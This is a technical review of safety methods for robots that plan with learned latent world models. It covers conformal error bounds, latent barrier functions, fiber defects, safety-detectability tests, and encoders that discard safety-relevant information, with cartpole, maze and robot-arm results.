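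Aladin and colleagues use a grid in two or three latent dimensions, but compute only where the corners of each cell go. They draw a ball around each predicted corner, with a radius based on the Lipschitz constant of the latent model. These balls can cover where the rest of the cell goes, but they do not account for the difference between the latent model and the real motion. Their results for the real system are empirical.

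### Probabilistic bounds on latent predictions

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use a statistical error bound in place of the missing worst-case bound. They train an encoder and a latent dynamics model on images, then measure the prediction errors on recorded steps held out of training. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a region around each prediction that should contain the true next latent point with a chosen probability.

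An error at any step of a run could matter, so each of the T steps gets a risk of δ/T to keep the total risk below δ. For ten steps and a total risk of 10%, each region must hold with 99% probability, which requires at least 99 recorded steps. The planner then computes a tube around its planned path that contains all the deviations these errors can cause, and it accepts the plan only if a classifier rates the whole tube as safe.

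The team tested the planner with 35 starts and goals in each of three tasks. A two-jointed arm had to keep one joint within a narrow range, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

| Method | Safe runs, jointed arm | Safe runs, cube | Safe runs, rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
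| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |

The comparison with the same planner is more informative because only the tubes differ, and they made a large difference for the cube and the rope. With only 35 runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 8% at 95% confidence.

The theorem guarantees only that the latent states stay inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that errors during the planned run follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, although the planner may choose actions that are rare in the recordings. It also treats deviations from the plan as linear. A tube inside the region that the classifier accepts is safe only if the classifier is correct about the states in the tube. Nath and colleagues adjust the classifier's threshold so that it accepts only a small share of the recorded unsafe images, but the theorem does not account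 for the remaining risk.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a smaller part of the loop. It leaves the large image encoder out of the set computation and passes zonotopes only through the policy that follows it. Conformal prediction then limits how far the action can change when the camera's position varies. This guarantee is probabilistic too, and it covers the robot's actions but not whether their consequences are safe.

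### Checking a whole set of states

A barrier function can also give a wrong result because the sensors do not measure the state exactly. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of Lutkus and colleagues to this case. Its system is a simulated drone that carries a load on a rod through a gate. An encoder takes an estimate of the system's 16 state variables, rather than an image, and compresses it to eight variables.

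The method surrounds the estimate with a zonotope of possible states, passes the zonotope through the encoder, and uses the lowest value of h in the result. For a linear barrier, this value is h at the centre minus a spread that depends on the zonotope's size and direction.

The average spread for vertical clearance was 0.070. If h is 0.05 at the estimated state, that point alone appears safe, but the lowest value in the set is −0.02. Subtracting a fixed margin of 0.031, the average spread over all barriers and time steps, would still leave 0.019, so the danger would go undetected. For the barrier that limits the load's swing, the spread was only 0.006, so the same margin would be about five times too large.

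Checking the whole set brought the drone and its load through the gate in all five test scenarios. Checking only the estimate succeeded in one scenario, and using a fixed margin succeeded in two. In 135 of 3,324 evaluations, the point check passed when the set check did not. The method takes under a millisecond per step, but it was tested in only five scenarios.

Wu and colleagues prove that a set check guarantees safety for every state in the set if the conjugacy error is small enough. The error in their trained system is too large. Its maximum over 547 test steps was 2.46, and subtracting its effect leaves safety margins of −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67 for the three barriers, while the theorem requires margins of at least zero. The drone's safety therefore has only empirical support. The team traces most of the error to extreme swings of the load near the edge of the training data.

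### Wrong predictions outside the training data

Errors of this kind affect every method that estimates a model's accuracy from recordings. The largest error in a test set is a lower bound on γ, because an untested state may have a larger error. Suppose a car drives at 1 metre per second and a slippery patch makes it travel 1.5 times as fast. A latent model that tracks its position in metres is then wrong by 0.5 metres per second. With L = 1 and α = 4, the required margin rises to 12.5 centimetres, so the 5 centimetres from the earlier example are no longer enough.

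In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated such a patch. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs without it and then let the car drive into it near an obstacle. One existing safety filter relies on several prediction networks and becomes more cautious when they disagree. On the patch the networks still agreed, although all were wrong, and the car crashed. Another filter checks whether its safety values are consistent with one another. They remained consistent because they came from the same wrong model, and the car crashed with this filter too.

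Cao and Bansal instead use the error the robot can observe. After each step, their filter measures the distance between the predicted latent point and the point encoded from the new image. From these distances it computes a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the lowest value of V, and replaces the proposed action if this value is too low. On the slippery patch, the observed error rose immediately, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

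The radius adapts by a simple rule. Let a be the share of errors that the filter currently allows to exceed the radius. After each step,

a ← a + λ(0.2 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. The rule does not assume that conditions stay the same, but a fixed upper limit on the radius, which prevents the search from including absurd latent points, comes from calibration runs.

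The team tested the filter on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs across four methods. In the hardest test, the camera images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), and the strongest competing filter rescued half as many failing runs as the new one. The new filter takes 39.59 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but well within the 67 milliseconds available.

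Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. For the real robot's settings and a run of 100 steps, the theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62% of the steps. This limit is very weak, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter intervenes. The larger errors could also occur at the most dangerous moments. The support for the filter therefore comes mainly from experiments, and Cao and Bansal state that the filter gives no formal guarantee of safety.

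The filter can respond only after an error has appeared, and only if the encoder's output reflects it. If the encoder discards whatever makes a situation dangerous, the predicted and observed latent points can match until the failure happens.

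## Safety information that an encoder discards

A *fiber* is the set of all real states that an encoder maps to the same latent point. If a car's encoder keeps position and drops speed, one fiber contains both a parked car and a car passing the same spot at 100 kilometres per hour.

For a given action, a latent safety filter gives the same output for every state that the encoder maps to the same latent point. If the action is safe in one of these states and dangerous in another, the filter misclassifies one of them. A better classifier can't help, because its input is identical in both cases.

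Some states share a latent point because the camera records them identically. A still frame without motion blur does not show velocity, so an encoder that reads single frames cannot keep it. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four released versions of LeWorldModel, which encodes one frame at a time. Linear probes predicted positions from the latent points with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but predicted velocities no better than chance. A second encoder that reads the same images can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the camera didn't record.

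### A hidden variable that grows without limit

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system that fails although every measurement in the latent space looks perfect. It has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = u + cx₂ and dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂.

Here u is the action. The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁. A state's true safety is S = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, and the state is unsafe when S is negative. Setting c = 0 means x₂ never affects x₁, and a negative a makes x₂ grow by itself.

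Suppose a = −1, ℓ = 0.5, and the controller always outputs u = 0. Two runs start with x₁ = 0. In run A, the hidden variable x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, while in run B it starts at 0.01.

| Time (s) | z in both runs | S in run A | x₂ in run B | S in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 5.3 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 29.8 | −13.9 |

The latent model dz/dt = u predicts the latent point exactly, so the conjugacy error is zero. The latent barrier h(z) = 1 − z equals 1 throughout both runs and satisfies the barrier inequality. Run B therefore passes a safety check based on h while becoming arbitrarily dangerous.

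This is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which applies only to latent points that no unsafe state maps to. There are no such points here because every fiber contains an unsafe state, but someone has to examine the true states to find that out.

A runtime monitor that works from the latent points and actions can't detect the failure either. It receives the same history in both runs, so it raises an alarm in both or in neither. The filter of Cao and Bansal gets more cautious when the encoded images depart from the model's predictions, but here they never do. Remembering more of the past doesn't help, because the histories are identical from the start.

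If c is not zero, x₂ affects the motion of z, and a monitor can compute x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. A small c amplifies measurement error. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured dz/dt becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂. Mootz and colleagues leave open how noise and the time needed to recover x₂ limit this method as c approaches zero.

### Three conditions for impossibility

A latent barrier certifies safety if its value never exceeds the true safety of any reachable state with that latent point. Mootz and colleagues prove that no such barrier exists for their example, because the system meets three conditions:

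- The discarded variable never affects the latent point.
- It grows by itself.
- True safety has no lower limit among the reachable states on a fiber.

The proof follows from the two runs. A barrier has one value at z = 0, and that value would have to be below S throughout run B. This is impossible because S falls without limit.

Without the third condition, a barrier can exist. Suppose true safety is 1 − x₁ − ℓ tanh(x₂), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The hidden variable x₂ still grows undetected, but it can lower safety by at most ℓ. The barrier h(z) = 1 − z − ℓ allows for this worst case. With ℓ = 0.5, the system is safe whenever z is at most 0.5.

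### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

When a barrier can exist, the next thing to know is how much it may overstate safety. Mootz and colleagues choose one reference state on each fiber and define the *fiber defect* D(z) as the largest value of

S(reference state) − S(x)

over all reachable states x on the fiber. It is zero if all these states are equally safe.

Suppose that the latent barrier h(z) never exceeds the true safety of the reference state. Any state x on the fiber then has S(x) ≥ S(reference state) − D(z) ≥ h(z) − D(z). The model error can lower h to −Lγ/α, the margin that Lutkus and colleagues derived. With D̄ for the largest defect on any reachable fiber, the *transfer bound* is

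S(x) ≥ h(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

The last limit is negative, so it does not yet prove safety. Engineers must subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the barrier inequality still holds at the tighter edge. If it does, the system stays where S is at least zero.

The two-variable system shows the effect of the defect when a = 0.8, b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and u = 0, with x₁ fixed at 0.5 and x₂ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since a is now positive, x₂ moves towards bx₁/a = 0.625 and never exceeds 0.8. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the fiber defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The transfer bound is therefore 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, a fifth of the margin that the barrier indicates. The system is still safe, and the bound exactly equals the true safety of a run that starts at x₂ = 0.8.

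Lowering a weakens the pull on x₂, so it settles at a higher value, without any effect on the latent barrier.

| a | Latent barrier | Fiber defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | infinite | none |

For more complicated systems, the exact range of the hidden variables may be unknown, so Mootz and colleagues derive a cruder bound. Suppose the hidden variables start within V₀ of zero, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least a, and the rest of the system pushes them with a strength of at most κ. Then they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. The fiber is at most twice that wide, and the defect is at most this width times the steepest rate at which safety changes along the fiber. For the example with a = 0.8, this gives 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, which is more than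 three times the actual defect of 0.4 and would rule out a barrier that in fact works.

### A test for linear systems

An engineer can directly test whether a latent barrier can work for a linear system. Suppose the state follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the latent point is z = Cx, and true safety changes at a constant rate along each direction of the state space. The engineer first finds all directions in which a deviation never affects the latent point, either immediately or through later motion. The engineer then checks whether true safety changes along any of these directions in which a deviation also grows by itself. If it doesn't, the system is *safety-detectable*.

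Mootz and colleagues prove that in a safety-detectable system, every latent barrier that meets the other conditions of the transfer bound carries over with a finite margin, and that in a system that is not safety-detectable, no continuous barrier does. The result assumes that the part of the state that affects the latent point stays bounded. It also excludes hidden variables whose deviations neither grow nor shrink. A steady push can make such a variable drift without limit, as x₂ does when a = 0.

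The two-variable system with a = −1 fails the test if ℓ = 0.5. It passes if ℓ = 0, because x₂ then has no effect on safety. The encoder may therefore discard an unstable variable as long as safety doesn't depend on it. The choice of controller can't change the test result, because two states that share all their latent points receive the same actions, and their difference evolves as if there were no controller. Engineers can therefore run the test before they design a controller.

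### Cartpole encoders with and without the cart's position

A pole balanced on a cart is a more physical example. The cart must stay on a track that extends 2 metres either side of the centre. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force on the cart but not on the cart's position or velocity. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity therefore allows an exact latent model. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs that had identical latent points and actions but different starting positions and velocities for the cart. In one run, the cart started at rest in the centre and ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

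They then trained small encoders that compress the four state variables to two numbers. All the encoders learned to support accurate latent predictions and to imitate an expert controller. Half also had to keep enough information for a linear formula to recover the cart's position. They trained 30 of each type and excluded one encoder without the position requirement, whose controller let the cart leave the track.

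True safety here is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end. The team called an estimated bound usable if the margins for model error and fiber defect did not take up the barrier's whole range.

| | Plain encoders | Trained to keep cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Range of model error | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
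| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error did not separate the two types and was on average higher for the better one, but the fiber defect separated them completely. A defect of 0.803 means that states with nearly the same latent point can differ in safety as much as the centre of the track and a point 1.6 metres from it.

The designers choose the barrier's rate α, and this choice partly determines how many of the 30 encoders have a usable bound. The number is 29 at α = 4 but only 3 at α = 1, because a smaller α enlarges the margin for model error. None of the plain encoders has a usable bound at any of the four rates the team tried.

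Mootz and colleagues estimated all these quantities from sample runs, so they present the results as a diagnosis, not a proof. All 59 remaining controllers kept the cart on the track in the tests, including the 30 whose encoders had no usable bound. In one run with the excluded plain encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier was still 0.26. The encoders received the true state, which a camera-based system doesn't have.

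### Dangers that the sensors do not show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two ways safety information can be missing from the observations themselves. In an *estimation gap*, the sensors do not reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a *prediction gap*, the sensors reveal a failure once it happens but give too little warning.

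To create an estimation gap, the team had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C, but a colour camera shows temperature poorly. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both colour and infrared images, but failed in 85% of trials with colour images alone.

To test for the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill clearly but not whether the bottle contains rice. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so once.

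In one simulation, a vehicle's filter learned the wrong behaviour from such data. The vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but colour images show the damage only after it leaves. A filter trained only on colour images learned to stop inside the zone, where no image shows damage, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive out.

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. For estimation gaps, they estimate *mutual information*, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label. They divide it by the label's total uncertainty, so 0 means the observation gives no information about the label and 1 means it determines the label.

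| Sensors | Information about overheating | Accuracy on overheating | Information about spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 0.96 |
| Infrared camera or touch sensor | 0.80 | 97% | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.85 | 98% | 0.97 |

The colour camera's 87% accuracy on overheating is not a strong result, because unsafe moments are rare. About 90% of the outcomes in the team's test predictions for the wax were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored about 90%. Mutual information shows the problem much more clearly, but the team's figure is only a lower-bound estimate, because they obtained it with a linear probe, which misses information stored in a more complicated form.

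For the rice, the colour camera scores 0.96 because it shows a spill already happening. Detecting the prediction gap requires the other diagnostic, which runs the world model 16 steps ahead and compares the predicted outcome with the real one. Overall, the models with and without touch were almost equally accurate, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

The team also tested two remedies for a robot that has only a colour camera when in use. For the wax, they trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its encoder contained no more information about overheating than before. The filter intervened early and erratically, at about 67 °C on average, versus about 71 °C for the filter with an infrared camera. It had learned from the infrared images to lift the pan, but the colour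 images still didn't show when to do so.

For the rice, conformal prediction set the spill probability above which the robot stops pouring, so that it would carry out about 12% of the actions that cause spills. The threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. Both robots then spilled from a full bottle in 14% of runs. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt, the robot with touch completed the motion in 60% of runs and the colour-only robot in 18%. Calibration can limit the failures that missing information causes, but the robot then refuses many safe actions.

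### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a given latent space forces a filter to refuse. Their method needs only recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous according to what happened next. The fiber defect is harder to use for this purpose because it requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety.

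Two recorded images almost never map to exactly the same latent point, so the method groups similar latent points and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. The first cell holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second holds 30 and one hazard, and the third holds 20 and nine hazards. The overlap is 50%, because 30 + 20 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a hazard.

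A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept none of the recorded hazards has to refuse the second and third cells, which together contain 50 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and would be zero for any encoder if the cells were small enough to hold one action each. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but means little as an absolute number. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within one cell, so the minimum does not apply to it.

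The team compared three latent spaces in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands at a random place in the maze, and only the camera images show where. The first latent space is the planner's own, which has 192 dimensions and comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The second, jointly trained space comes from the same kind of model with an extra training term for predicting the labels. The third has 20 dimensions and comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The filter for each space used a classifier and a conformal threshold that should let through at most 2% of hazards.

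| Latent space | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. But this limit counts collisions with walls and with the block together, so a filter can meet it while missing a much larger share of the block collisions. The filter on the planner's latent space missed them because that space hardly represents the block. The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent space distinguished none of the pairs, the jointly trained filter distinguished 10%, and the filter on the separate encoder distinguished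 86%.

The planner without any filter also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. The separate encoder's filter cut these shares to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of runs ended in a wall collision, mainly because these filters stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal.

The refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier learned. A classifier that received the full state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder, even though no input could be more informative than the full state. The results come from one maze, with one training run for each of the two world models. There is stronger evidence that the planner's latent space had discarded information about the block, because the two latent points in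 a scene pair were almost identical.

### Why training causes such losses

The cause must be the training, because the block was visible in the images and 192 numbers are more than enough to encode its position. Joint-embedding training has one loss term for accurate latent predictions and another that keeps the latent points spread out, usually in a Gaussian distribution, so that the encoder can't map every image to the same point. Neither term specifies which information the encoder should keep.

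Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards everything unstable. One of their examples has two *modes*, directions in which the state moves independently. Without any action, a deviation in the stable mode shrinks to 0.85 of its size at each step, and one in the unstable mode grows by a factor of 1.25. An encoder could keep only the stable mode, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The model can then perfectly predict the next latent point, which is 0.85 times the current point z plus the effect of the action. If the stable mode is Gaussian, the latent points are too. Meanwhile, with no action, a deviation of 0.01 in the discarded mode grows to 0.87 in 20 steps.

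Typical recordings make this outcome more likely because a controller that keeps a system near its balance point produces data with little movement in the unstable direction. In the same example, the starting states vary 30 times as much in the stable direction as in the unstable one, so an encoder that can keep only one number gains little by using it for the unstable direction.

For linear systems, Toso and colleagues also prove that a controller working from latent points can stabilise the system only if every mode that doesn't die out by itself affects those points. This condition is stricter than safety-detectability, which allows the encoder to drop unstable modes that safety doesn't depend on.

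Their remedy extends action inference from one step to several by training a network to infer a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent points. In a linear system, if this network is always exactly right, the encoder can't have discarded any direction that the actions can reach in that many steps. Otherwise two different action sequences would lead from the same first latent point to the same last one, and the network could not infer both correctly.

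The team tested this on a pole on a cart, using a standard feedback controller computed from each latent model's behaviour near the upright position. The controller balanced the pole in none of ten trials with ordinary training and in all ten with action inference. The encoder received all four state variables along with the images, so its input was complete. But planners that search through possible action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the ordinary model. Its latent space must therefore have kept some information about the falling pole, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of complete loss than one might expect from the proof.

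Training an encoder to infer actions only helps preserve information about things those actions can change. In the maze, the ball can't move the block, and the planner's world model lost the block even though its training included inferring actions. Similarly, in a test in *Sensorimotor World Models*, the encoder kept a dot that the actions moved and dropped one that moved randomly. The paper presents this as an advantage because it removes distractions, but the dropped object could also be something that matters for safety, such as another car.

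*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) isolated this effect using tiny images in which one corner patch switches at random between two values. The patch determines the correct action, but the agent can't influence it. After the encoder was trained by prediction, a linear probe could read the patch from the latent space with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Also training the encoder to infer the agent's actions, which were random, gave 52%. With prediction alone, enlarging the latent space from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the accuracy only to 56%. The patch was an extreme case because its next value was unpredictable. When it changed more predictably, the encoder trained by prediction did keep it.

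An encoder can also discard information about the object that the actions control. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), Zhu, Penachio and colleagues trained a model on scenes with one ball that bounces freely and another that responds to actions. Distances between latent points correlated at 0.40 with changes in the free ball's position, but at −0.0008 with changes in the controlled ball's position. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) describes how an encoder could also satisfy the prediction term by storing a static background, which is easy to predict because it hardly changes.

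### What each remedy can restore

Training with safety labels can make an encoder keep information that prediction alone would drop. Few labels may be enough. In Pendharkar's test, labelling 2% of the recorded steps with a reward raised the probe's accuracy to 77%, and labelling all of them raised it to 100%. Zhu and colleagues instead trained the encoder to output the positions of named objects, which restored the controlled ball. But the jointly trained encoder in the maze lost most information about the block even though it was trained with labels. Labels compete with the other training terms, and they protect only the distinctions that someone has labelled, so an encoder trained on collision labels may still discard the temperature of a pan.

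If a model is trained to reconstruct its images, nobody has to choose which features it should keep. In Pendharkar's test, such a model kept the patch perfectly, but it also kept every irrelevant feature, which loses some of the compression that makes proofs feasible.

A separate safety encoder learns from the labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged, so the two training objectives no longer compete. It can recover anything the images show, such as the block, but not the temperature of the wax or the contents of an opaque bottle. The planner still lacks the safety information, so in the maze it kept proposing pushes that the filter rejected. Braking prevents a collision but doesn't find a way around the block, and the filter braked at least once in 57% of the runs with a reachable goal.

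When the danger leaves no trace in the images, only another sensor can supply the information. For velocity, several frames from the same camera are enough. Zhang and colleagues added latent numbers computed from the differences between successive frames, and a simulated pendulum that had to stop at a target ended 55% closer to it. To detect the wax's temperature, the robot needs the infrared camera while it is working, because training with infrared images did not make the temperature visible in colour ones. The encoder can still discard a new sensor's readings, as it discarded the block, so engineers have to measure the fiber defect or the overlap again after adding one.
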